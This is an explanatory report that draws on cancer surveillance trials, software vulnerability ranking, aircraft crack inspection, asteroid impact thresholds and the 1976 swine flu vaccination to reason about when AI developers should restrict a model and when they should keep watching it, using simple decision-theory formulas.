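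Thyroid cancer diagnoses rose from 46.6 per 100,000 in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*. (These rates are higher than those of Park and colleagues because the researchers adjusted for age differently.) Deaths did not rise and fall with diagnoses. People with high incomes had more screening, diagnoses and surgical complications, while people with low incomes had a higher death rate. For lung cancer and stroke, which the researchers checked for comparison, people with high incomes had fewer cases and fewer deaths. Thyroid diagnoses seem to have depended largely on who could get a scan.

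It is less clear why the numbers fell. Korean doctors began a public debate about overdiagnosis in 2014, but Oh and colleagues note that the decline started in 2012. They suggest that new guidelines on which thyroid lumps to investigate may have started the decline and that the debate then sped it up. Three years is also a short time to see whether fewer diagnoses lead to more deaths from such a slow disease.

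A later study gives some cause for concern. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients and grouped them by year of diagnosis. The death rate from thyroid cancer was 0.76 per 1,000 person-years (a thousand patients followed for one year each) among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues ask whether doctors have been overlooking high-risk patients.

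Some of this rise is expected. If doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, the remaining patients are sicker on average, so their death rate goes up even if no additional person dies. Diagnoses had nearly halved since 2012, which could roughly double the death rate among patients, but it rose about three and a half times. Shorter follow-up may explain some of the rest, because the 2018 patients were followed for at most two years and people with advanced cancer tend to die early. Deaths in the Korean population as a whole had continued to decline, so there was no sign of a large reversal. But the study does not rule out that some dangerous cancers went unnoticed when doctors cut back.

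### Watching prostate cancer

Korea's experience suggests that doctors were treating too many people, but it can't show what happens to a patient who waits after a diagnosis. The ProtecT trial in the United Kingdom was designed to find this out for prostate cancer. Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 had a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises when a man has a prostate tumour. Doctors found cancer that appeared confined to the prostate in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 agreed to have their care assigned at random.

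The men assigned to monitoring had a PSA test every three months for a year and every six to twelve months after that. A rise of 50% or more within a year, or any concern from the man or his doctor, led to a review. The doctors could then continue monitoring, do more tests or offer treatment. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) reported the results after a median of 15 years of follow-up.

| | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
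|---|---|---|---|
| Men assigned | 545 | 553 | 545 |
| Died of prostate cancer | 17 (3.1%) | 12 (2.2%) | 16 (2.9%) |
| Cancer spread to other parts of the body | 51 (9.4%) | 26 (4.7%) | 27 (5.0%) |
| Had surgery, radiotherapy or similar treatment by the end | 333 (61.1%) | 500 (90.4%) | 504 (92.5%) |

The differences in deaths from prostate cancer could easily be due to chance (P = 0.53), but with only 45 such deaths, the trial could not rule out a real difference. The results are compatible with anything from surgery cutting the death rate by about two-thirds to surgery raising it by about two-fifths. The risk of dying from prostate cancer was small in every group, and far more of the men died of other causes.

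However, about twice as many men in the monitoring group had cancer that spread, and more of them needed long-term drugs to suppress the hormones that feed the tumour. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review, cautions that similar death rates do not make the options equivalent in other respects. It also notes that the trial's doctors relied mainly on PSA and lacked the MRI scans doctors use now, so modern surveillance may do better.

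Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra spread to lead to extra deaths by year 15, but it did not. Of the 22 monitored men whose cancer had spread by year 10, three had died of it by year 15, compared with seven of ten such men in the radiotherapy group. These numbers are very small, and newer drugs probably helped, but the results led the researchers to question whether spread is a good proxy for death in men like these.

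The trial also cannot show that prostate cancer is safe to ignore, because most of the monitored men eventually had treatment. About 30% had treatment within three years, often without any evidence that the cancer had progressed. Hamdy and colleagues attributed this to anxiety among patients or doctors. By the end, 24.4% of the monitored group were alive and had never had treatment for the cancer. ProtecT therefore compares treating everyone at once with treating many of them later.

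Doctors were not good at picking out the dangerous cases in advance. At the start they judged that about 77% of the men had low-risk disease, but newer classification methods placed as many as a third at intermediate or high risk. Of the 104 men whose cancer spread, 53 had started with the lowest grade of tumour. Monitoring still worked tolerably well, mainly because the disease progressed so slowly that doctors had time to correct their mistakes.

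### Watching breast and thyroid tumours

The evidence for watching is much less mature for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells line the milk ducts of the breast but have not grown beyond them. About 20% to 40% of untreated cases become invasive cancer within ten years, according to *Trends in Nonsurgical Management for Low-Risk, Hormone Receptor–Positive Ductal Carcinoma In Situ*. Most patients have surgery, even though most would probably not develop invasive cancer within ten years without it.

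The COMET trial in the United States randomly assigned nearly 1,000 women with low-risk DCIS to usual care, which centres on surgery, or to active monitoring. *Imaging Ductal Carcinoma In Situ in the Era of De-Escalation* reports that after two years, 4.2% of the monitoring group had invasive cancer in the same breast, compared with 5.9% of the usual-care group. The researchers had set a limit beforehand on how much worse monitoring could be than usual care, and the result was within it.

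Two years of follow-up is too short to settle the question. Thorat (2025), in *COMETgazing*, notes that in an earlier trial, the median time to invasive disease was 4.9 years among women who developed it after surgery with no further treatment. Many of the cancers in COMET were probably there from the start, since a biopsy samples only part of the affected area and can miss an invasive tumour. That may also explain why usual care had the higher rate of invasive cancer, because pathologists examining the tissue removed in surgery find cancers that would have gone unseen for longer under monitoring.

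A Japanese trial, LORETTA, had a less encouraging result. Women with low-risk DCIS took tamoxifen, which blocks the effects of oestrogen on breast tissue, instead of having surgery. The researchers had set 7% as the highest acceptable rate of invasive cancer at five years. Their interim estimate was 9.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.2% to 16.1%, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. Survival remained high. LORETTA had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how the women would have fared with surgery.

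Small thyroid cancers have the longest record of successful watching. In 1993, Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, began offering patients with low-risk papillary tumours of 1 cm or less a choice between immediate surgery and observation. Those who chose observation had an ultrasound scan after six months and then every year. *Clinical Trials of Active Surveillance of Papillary Microcarcinoma of the Thyroid* (Miyauchi, 2016) reported on 1,235 of them. By ten years, tumours had grown by 3 mm or more in 8% of these patients, and cancer had newly spread to the lymph nodes in 3.8%.

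Surgery still worked for patients whose tumours progressed. *A decade of thyroidology* records that none of the patients under observation had died of the disease or developed distant spread. Immediate surgery was also estimated to cost about four times as much as observation. *Recent Advances in the Surgical Management of Thyroid Cancer* describes a Korean study of 755 patients under observation, of whom 9.6% progressed over an average of 41 months. The Korean researchers also counted smaller amounts of growth, which makes progression look faster.

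Kuma's patients chose their own care, so directly comparing those who had surgery with those who waited could be misleading. The hospital also excluded people with signs of aggressive disease. The results show that watching is safe for carefully selected patients with this cancer, and even that took doctors a long time to establish. *Trends in the Implementation of Active Surveillance for Low-Risk Papillary Thyroid Microcarcinomas* reports that some of the hospital's own surgeons were slow to offer observation because nobody had direct evidence that it was safe. Japanese guidelines adopted observation in 2011, 18 years after the hospital began offering it.

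### What makes watching safe

Watching worked best where the disease grew slowly compared with the time between tests. If a tumour takes a decade to become dangerous, yearly scans give about ten chances to catch it. The same schedule would be useless for anaplastic thyroid cancer, which can kill within months.

Doctors also need a sign of progression that they can measure while there is still time to act. Tumour size on an ultrasound scan is a good one. PSA is less reliable. *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety* reports that the ProtecT staff told the men so, warning them that their cancer might progress undetected and that they might miss the chance of a cure.

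Watching makes sense only if treatment will still work after a delay. If a small thyroid cancer spreads to a lymph node during observation, a surgeon can remove the thyroid and the node together. Smulever and Pitoia's 2023 review, *Conservative management of low-risk papillary thyroid carcinoma*, found that this rescue surgery dealt easily with the few cases of lymph-node spread. The evidence is weaker for DCIS, because few women have been observed for long enough yet.

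Finally, surveillance only works if patients come back, because losing track of them amounts to deciding not to treat them. ProtecT had complete clinical follow-up for 98% of its men, which is unusually high and may be hard to match in ordinary practice.

Some of these conditions also bear on whether to look for a disease at all. In 1968, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten criteria for screening in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a World Health Organization report that doctors still use. The criteria include a recognisable early stage, a good understanding of how the disease develops from that stage, an accepted treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. Thyroid scanning in Korea did badly on several of these. Doctors could find tiny tumours long before they knew which would grow, and for years they operated on nearly all of them.

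### How far the comparison holds for AI

These studies were not about AI, so applying their results to it is an argument by analogy. A model with a worrying test result would correspond to the patient, its dangerous ability to the tumour, and a restriction to the treatment. The two cases differ in several ways, most of which make watching more dangerous for AI than for a slow cancer.

The ProtecT trial followed more than 500 monitored men with similar tumours, so doctors can say that about 3% of them died of prostate cancer. Only a few AI models reach a new level of ability in any year, and each differs from those before it, so nobody can say what percentage of models with a given score will contribute to a disaster. A wrong decision about one widely used model could also harm a great many people at once, while a doctor's wrong decision to wait harms one patient.

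AI developers have no untreated comparison group either, because a company usually adds a safeguard for all users or for all but a vetted few. Open-weight models are the closest thing to an untreated group, but they have tended to be less capable than the best closed models and may attract different users.

Attackers, unlike tumours, change their behaviour when they are watched. They can split a suspicious task between several accounts, move to another company's model, or return after a ban, as the operator behind the chikungunya application did within days. So a year without warning signs is less reassuring for an AI model than a year of steady PSA results is for a patient.

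Consent is another difference. The men in ProtecT accepted the risk of waiting for themselves, after staff had explained it to them. The people an AI-assisted attack would injure have mostly not agreed to anything, and the company that decides to wait may be earning money from the model in the meantime. A patient's willingness to accept a 3% risk of death to avoid surgery doesn't establish what risk a company may impose on strangers.

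AI also changes much faster than the cancers that doctors have learned to watch. Some men in ProtecT lived for 10 to 20 years after their cancer had spread, whereas AI models can improve markedly within months. A released model's parameters stay the same unless the developer updates them, but it can still become more dangerous as people find better prompts and tools for it, as in the case Barnett and Thiergart describe. A developer who tests a model only before release would miss that change.

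The comparison with medicine works better for individual requests to a model than for the model as a whole. A large company handles millions of requests, and a mistake on most of them does little harm, so it can measure error rates much as doctors do. For example, it could ask experts to review a random sample of blocked requests to estimate how many were harmless.

Several of medicine's lessons don't depend on having many patients. One is length bias, which probably distorts the record of AI findings too. People remember an ability misused within days of a model's release as an incident, while an ability nobody misuses stays on the list of unrealised dangers for years. That list will contain a disproportionate share of harmless findings, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict how the next finding will turn out.

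Lead time can mislead in a similar way. If a company starts testing its models six months earlier, the average time between a warning and any resulting harm will grow by six months, even if the company prevents no harm. The extra time helps only if someone uses it to repair software, warn likely targets or build a safeguard. The number of dangers found and the time before they cause harm are therefore poor measures of whether testing protects anyone.

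Korea also shows why a finding should be kept separate from the response to it. Most of the harm from finding small thyroid tumours came from removing them all, when doctors could have recorded many of them and waited. A developer can also record a test result and wait, if it has decided beforehand what would make it act. ProtecT suggests that sticking to such a plan is hard, since many men had treatment early without any sign that their cancer had progressed. People frightened by a finding may abandon the plan, and so may a company under public pressure.

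Doctors who cut back on treatment still have to find the minority of cancers that are dangerous. Kim and colleagues could not tell whether Korean doctors had begun to miss some of these, partly because the study's database did not record how advanced each cancer was at diagnosis. An AI company that relaxes a safeguard would face the same problem if it had not kept records of what the safeguard blocked.

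AI models differ most clearly in whether they meet the condition that treatment must still work later. A company that runs a model on its own computers can tighten a classifier or withdraw access, although it cannot take back help the model has already given. Once the company has published the model's parameters, it can no longer tighten the classifier or withdraw access. The medical argument for watching depends on doctors still being able to treat the patient if they turn out to be wrong, so it does not support releasing an open-weight model in the hope of restricting it later.

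## How do other fields handle hazards that may not mature?

Doctors can watch a small tumour because it grows slowly and they can still treat it later. Other fields face hazards that are faster, harder to see or harder to fix late, and have developed different rules. Security teams can't repair every software flaw at once, so they rank flaws by how likely an attack is. Aircraft engineers assume that metal parts contain cracks too small to find, and calculate how often to look for them. Astronomers have agreed how probable an asteroid strike must be before anyone starts to prepare. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against an epidemic that never came, and critics drew a rule from the programme's mistakes.

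### Software flaws: repair first what attackers use

Most publicly known software flaws have an entry in a list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Nearly all of them are latent hazards. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, studied about 25,000 flaws and found that attackers exploited only a few percent in the first year. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google saw attacks on just 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The true share is probably higher, because Google can't see every attack and many of the flaws were only a few months old.

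The best-known way of ranking software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. The score depends on how hard a flaw is to exploit, what access an attacker needs, and what damage could follow. It does not measure whether anyone will try to exploit the flaw. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, points out that a flaw rated 9.8 in an obscure program can be less dangerous than one rated 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using.

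The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days, so a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance (GitHub, 2024). *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the firm that builds the system, argues that a team repairing everything with a CVSS severity score of 7 or more would have to act on over half of all published flaws. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports that, of the roughly 3,700 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more in mid-2026, 95% had an EPSS score below 5% and only 32 had a score of 50% or more.

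Small chances add up across many flaws. If the 3,500 or so severe flaws with low scores had an average 1% chance of being exploited within a month, attackers would exploit about 35 of them. The forecast covers attacks anywhere in the world, so a team has to work out whether its own systems are exposed.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers have already used. It held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, including 245 added that year, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. The catalogue is incomplete. Oligo Security, a vendor, notes that the tracking company VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 884 flaws in the same year, usually before CISA listed them. Google counted only 127. These organisations presumably see different attacks and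 use different inclusion rules, so even the number of flaws that have already led to attacks is uncertain.

A decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) turns this evidence into action. In the version described in CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, an analyst answers five questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw?
- How much control would an attacker gain?
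- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- How widely do essential services rely on the product?
- How badly could an attack affect the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Under "Track", the team repairs the flaw in a normal update and reassesses it if new information appears. "Track*" has the same timetable but requires closer monitoring. Under "Attend", the team involves supervisors and repairs the flaw sooner. Under "Act", it involves the organisation's leaders and repairs the flaw as soon as possible. Even flaws at the lowest level are eventually repaired.

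In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to follow a similar rule. How quickly an agency must repair a flaw depends on whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. If a flaw rates as dangerous on all four counts, the agency must repair it within three days and check whether anyone has already broken in. At one large agency, only 1% of flaws needed a repair that fast and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

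The deadlines depend on each system's circumstances, and an agency can change its deadline by taking the system off the internet, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes. Agencies may not be able to meet these deadlines, however. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, said on LinkedIn that he doubted more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline yet.

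### How AI has changed the numbers

AI models have become very good at finding flaws, especially in old code. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that before June 2026 Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had exploited only three of September's 975.

The number of flaws published across the industry passed 70,000 by the end of September. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, reports that this was 105% more than a year earlier, while additions to the list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) grew by 37%. The ratio of newly listed exploited flaws to published flaws therefore fell by about a third.

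Thyroid scanning in South Korea had a similar effect, but deaths from thyroid cancer stayed stable, whereas attacks on software have increased. Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, or about 18 a month, compared with fewer than 11 a month in 2025. The percentage of known flaws that are exploited can fall even while the number exploited rises.

VulnCheck found that flaws discovered by AI were neither more nor less likely than others to lead to attacks in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*. But they may do more damage when attackers use them. Google found that half of the flaws probably discovered by AI would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI tools at sensitive systems.

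When attackers do exploit a flaw, they often do so quickly. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average of three days between disclosure and attack, as Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports. The true average is probably longer, because the data doesn't yet include flaws that attackers will first exploit next year. Rosendahl found that a third of the exploited flaws dated from 2025 or earlier.

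Security teams have to react to some flaws within days and keep reassessing others for years. In October, attackers began using flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. CISA gave federal agencies only until that Thursday to deal with them, even though it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

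### Aircraft cracks: inspect before they become dangerous

Every flight loads and unloads an aircraft's structure, and over thousands of flights this can make cracks grow in the metal. Engineers used to rely mainly on retiring each part at the end of a set "safe life", before they expected cracks to matter. In December 1969, a US Air Force F-111 lost a wing after only about 100 hours of flying because of a manufacturing flaw in the metal. The Air Force then adopted damage tolerance, in which engineers assume that a part already has a crack and work out how long the crack would take to become dangerous. US rules for new airliner designs followed in 1978.

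They can do this because cracks grow in a fairly regular way. Paul Paris and Fazil Erdogan described the pattern in 1963 in what engineers now call the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the crack's length and N is the number of loading cycles, so da/dN is the growth per cycle. ΔK is the range of stress intensity at the crack's tip during one cycle. Engineers measure C and m for each material in a laboratory. For a simple crack, ΔK = Δσ√(πa), where Δσ is the change in stress during the cycle. A longer crack has a larger ΔK, so it grows faster.

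Suppose inspectors can reliably find a crack once it is 5 mm long, and the part could fail at 45 mm. Each flight is one cycle with a stress change of 100 megapascals, m is 3 and C is 10^−10 (with lengths in metres). Adding up the growth from 5 mm to 45 mm gives:

N = 2(1/√0.005 − 1/√0.045) / [C(Δσ√π)³] ≈ 34,000 flights

Engineers divide this number by a safety factor. With a factor of three, they would order an inspection about every 11,300 flights, which gives inspectors three chances to find the crack. If each inspection finds it 90% of the time, the chance of missing it three times is one in 1,000, provided the misses are independent. They may not be, because a crack hidden under a fitting can escape every inspection. Mechanics normally repair the part once inspectors find a crack, so the tolerance is for cracks that nobody has found yet.

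The safety factor also covers mistakes in the calculation. If the stress were 20% higher than assumed, the crack would reach 45 mm in about 19,600 flights, and inspectors would still have at least one chance to find it.

The crack in this example takes three-quarters of its 34,000 flights to reach 20 mm and only the last quarter to grow the remaining 25 mm. Finding the crack at 2.5 mm would therefore gain inspectors about 21,000 flights, while redesigning the part to survive a 90 mm crack would gain only about 5,000.

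The calculation can fail if engineers assume the wrong kind of damage. In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its cabin roof in flight, killing a flight attendant. Many small cracks had joined along a row of rivets, so a calculation for a single crack was of little use. The airline's inspections had also missed the damage.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4: agree the thresholds beforehand

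Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was roughly 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. By late January 2025, NASA put that chance at more than 1%. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, fell to about 0.3% two days later, and reached 0.004% by 24 February.

This rise and collapse is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. Astronomers might at first know only that it will cross somewhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. Better measurements then shorten the line to 400,000 km. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed. Once a further measurement shortens the line enough to exclude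 Earth, the chance drops to almost zero.

A properly calculated 3% chance of impact already accounts for what later measurements might show, so the earlier rise in the estimate didn't mean it would keep rising, though people following the news could easily have thought so. About 97 of every 100 such alarms should end in a miss.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 on the Torino scale, which rates asteroid threats from 0 to 10. Level 3 means there is at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. It merits attention from astronomers, and from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away. According to the scale's description, new observations will most likely reduce a level 3 rating to 0, as they did for 2024 YR4.

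Two international groups set up after a United Nations recommendation had more specific thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact, and it issued one for this asteroid on 29 January. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group starts studying space missions if the chance is above 1%, the object is larger than about 50 metres, and the impact could come within 50 years. Preparations on the ground, such as planning evacuations, begin only above 10%, for objects larger than about 20 metres that could hit within 20 years. The asteroid met the threshold for a warning and probably the one for studying missions, but it never came close to the threshold for preparations on the ground.

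The first steps were cheap and gave astronomers time to learn more before anyone had to consider expensive ones. That time was limited because the asteroid was moving away and would be out of sight from spring 2025 until 2028. If the risk had still been 3% when the asteroid went out of sight, governments would have had to choose between starting work on a mission that was probably unnecessary and waiting until only about four years before the possible impact.

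### Swine flu in 1976: prepare without committing

In early 1976, an influenza virus related to one found in pigs spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One soldier died, and blood tests suggested that the virus had infected about 230. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which many scientists linked to a similar virus. They told President Gerald Ford that widespread swine flu was a strong possibility but gave no numerical probability. On 24 March, Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and Congress provided $135 million.

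Vaccination began on 1 October. By then the southern hemisphere had been through its winter, and nobody had found the virus spreading beyond Fort Dix. Clinics vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues later counted 532 cases among vaccinated people, 32 of whom died. Some of these people would have become ill anyway, and the researchers estimated that the vaccine caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

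The epidemic never came. The vaccine cannot take the credit, because the outbreak had died out months before the first injection.

Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the programme for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). One of their main criticisms was that officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it as a single decision. Manufacturers had to start in the spring because growing the vaccine in eggs took months, but officials could have decided later whether to vaccinate people in the autumn. Because they had committed to both, they had no planned point at which a lack of new cases would make them stop.

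At a meeting of the government's vaccine advisers in March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would change their minds about vaccinating. Neustadt and Fineberg thought officials should have pursued his question. Officials might, for example, have specified how many new outbreaks would justify starting vaccination.

Officials had a serious reason not to just store the vaccine. Influenza can cross a country in weeks, and a vaccinated person needs about two weeks to develop protection. If clinics had waited for the first new outbreak, then vaccinated 45 million people at the pace they achieved, they would have finished when the epidemic was well under way. David Sencer, who led the Centers for Disease Control during the programme, still defended the decision 30 years later, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

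Sencer's argument could justify vaccinating before any new cases appeared, but not deciding to do so in March. Officials could have ordered the vaccine, prepared the clinics and looked at the evidence again in September. They might still have gone ahead, and the review would have barely delayed them.

### Speed, visibility and reversibility

The four hazards differ in ways that explain much of the difference between the rules.

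| Hazard | How fast it matures | How well people can observe it | Whether they can reverse the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Days for some, years for others | Partly, since many attacks go unseen | Usually, though a repair can disrupt a system |
| Aircraft crack | Thousands of flights, at a rate engineers can calculate | Well, if inspectors look in the right place | Yes, a grounded aircraft can fly again |
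| Asteroid | Years, with a known date | Very well, while telescopes can see it | Yes for planning, no for a deflection |
| Swine flu | Weeks once it spreads | Poorly until people fall ill | Yes for a stockpile, no for an injection |

How fast a hazard develops matters mainly relative to how long the response takes. Four years is a short warning if the response is a space mission that takes that long to build, while three days can be enough to install a repair that already exists. Preparing a response early can therefore make it safer to wait before using it. An AI developer that has already built and tested a classifier can switch it on within hours, much as a health service with a vaccine stockpile can start vaccinating sooner.

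AI-assisted hacking most resembles the software case, because defenders see enough attacks to rank their responses by what criminals actually use. An AI-assisted biological attack would be more like the flu, with few early signs and possibly very little time to respond once it began.

Aircraft engineers use the Paris law to estimate how fast a crack will grow, so they can schedule several inspections before it becomes dangerous. AI researchers can measure how quickly models improve at a task, but they have no tested equation for how long a given capability takes to lead to harm. A developer that tests its models every six months therefore can't show that it will have several chances to catch the danger in time.

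More observation also resolves less uncertainty for AI than it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. The asteroid's path already determined whether it would hit Earth, and each measurement brought astronomers closer to knowing the answer, but no test of an AI model can measure whether people will decide to misuse it.

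## When is it better to act at once than to wait?

Developers and governments can use decision theory to work out how likely a danger must be before a restriction does more good than harm, and when it is better to monitor the danger instead. The theory doesn't predict whether anyone will misuse a model.

### How likely does a danger have to be?

Meteorologists use a simple rule to advise people who can pay for protection against bad weather. A fruit grower should pay to protect a crop from frost if the expected saving is greater than the cost. The same reasoning applies to restricting an AI model, and it needs four quantities:

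- C is the cost of the restriction for a year, including the cost to users.
- L is the loss if the danger is real and nobody restricts the model, in the same units as C.
- p is the probability that the danger is real, meaning that it would cause this loss within the year.
- e is the fraction of the loss that the restriction would prevent.

If the developer does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it restricts the model, it pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Restricting is therefore better when:

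p > C/(eL)

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 1, L is 1,000 and e is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.2%. A developer that puts p at 1% should restrict, because the expected total is 6 with the restriction and 10 without it.

When a developer imposes a restriction because of an estimated 1% chance of harm, the restriction will turn out to have been unnecessary in 99 out of 100 cases. If the estimate was sound, the developer was still right to impose it, so the absence of harm afterwards doesn't show that the decision was a mistake.

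The threshold depends on whose costs and losses the developer counts. If a company would bear all of C but only 1% of L, its threshold would be 20% instead of 0.2%. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure because many of the harms fall on third parties, while a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Users also bear part of C, which lowers the company's threshold, but probably not enough to close the gap.

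The threshold also rises if the restriction does little good. If a rival already offers a similar model, e might be 0.05, and p would have to exceed 2%.

### When is watching better?

Watching costs something too, so let M be the cost of monitoring. Let h be the probability that a real hazard matures before anyone can respond. If that happens, the developer suffers the whole loss. Otherwise it recognises the danger in time, restricts the model, and ends up with the same costs as if it had restricted at the start. Watching is better than restricting at once when:

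M + p·h·e·L < C[1 − p(1 − h)]

The left side is the cost of monitoring plus the expected extra loss from reacting too late. The right side is the cost of the restriction multiplied by the probability that the developer will never have to impose it.

With the earlier figures of 1% for p and 0.1 for M, if h is 10%, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.991, so watching is better. If h is 20%, the left side is 1.1 and the right side is 0.992, so the developer should restrict at once. The two options are equally good when h is about 18%.

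The next table uses the same C, L, e and M to show how the best choice depends on p and h.

| Chance that a real hazard outruns the response (h) | Watching beats doing nothing if p is above | Restricting at once beats watching if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 15% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

Without monitoring, the developer should restrict once p passes 0.2%. With monitoring that fails 10% of the time, it can wait until p reaches 1.8%.

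When monitoring costs little and p is small, watching is better than acting at once only if h is less than roughly C/(peL). If the expected preventable loss is five times the cost of the restriction, h has to be below about 20%. If it is 100 times the cost, as it could be for a potential catastrophe, h has to be below about 1%, so watching requires near certainty that the response will come in time.

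The calculation assumes that a late restriction is as burdensome and as effective as an early one, provided it comes before the hazard matures. It also weighs even very large losses only in proportion to their size, and it assumes that watching raises no false alarms. If false alarms sometimes led the developer to restrict a harmless model, with the full burden of a restriction, watching would still be the better choice with h at 10% as long as this happened to fewer than about 39% of harmless models. That margin may not be generous, because needlessly early treatment was common in the ProtecT trial.

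Estimating h is hard, because AI has no counterpart to the Paris law for aircraft cracks. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a theoretical model of how testing falls behind. They place models on a single scale of danger and assume that a test can reveal only what a model can already do. If the tests are equally sensitive along the scale, the chance of having noticed that models have passed a threshold is:

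1 − exp(−kd)

Here d is how far the models have gone past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. When the models cross the threshold, d is zero, so the chance of having noticed is also zero. If k is 1, the chance is 63% once the models are one unit past the threshold and 95% at three units. A developer that waits for a positive test will usually learn of the danger late. In their simulations, Bova and colleagues found that uncertainty about the pace of progress and competition between developers could make the delay worse. They recommend spending on tests for dangers close to what models can do now and for much more severe ones. They did not fit their mathematical model to real evaluations, and its use of a single scale of danger is a big simplification.

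Monitoring also has to be continuous. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust a model or users change their behaviour. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true.

### What do experts think the numbers are?

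The Forecasting Research Institute has collected estimates that correspond roughly to p and e. Its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates under 13 different assumptions about what AI could do, and again under different assumptions about safeguards.

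| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| As above, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 1.25 percentage points, so e is 68%. If the aim is only to remove the risk that AI adds to the original 0.3%, e is about 89%. Both figures assume that developers keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and that major economies require DNA suppliers to check customers and orders. An AI company controls only some of these measures, so neither figure is a good estimate of what its own classifier would achieve.

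The median estimate is also slightly lower for an AI system that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus than for one that does well on a troubleshooting test, even though the first seems much more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may include risk from other improvements in AI, because a forecaster who assumes that AI has the troubleshooting skill may also assume that it has improved in many other ways. Restricting help with troubleshooting would not remove that additional risk.

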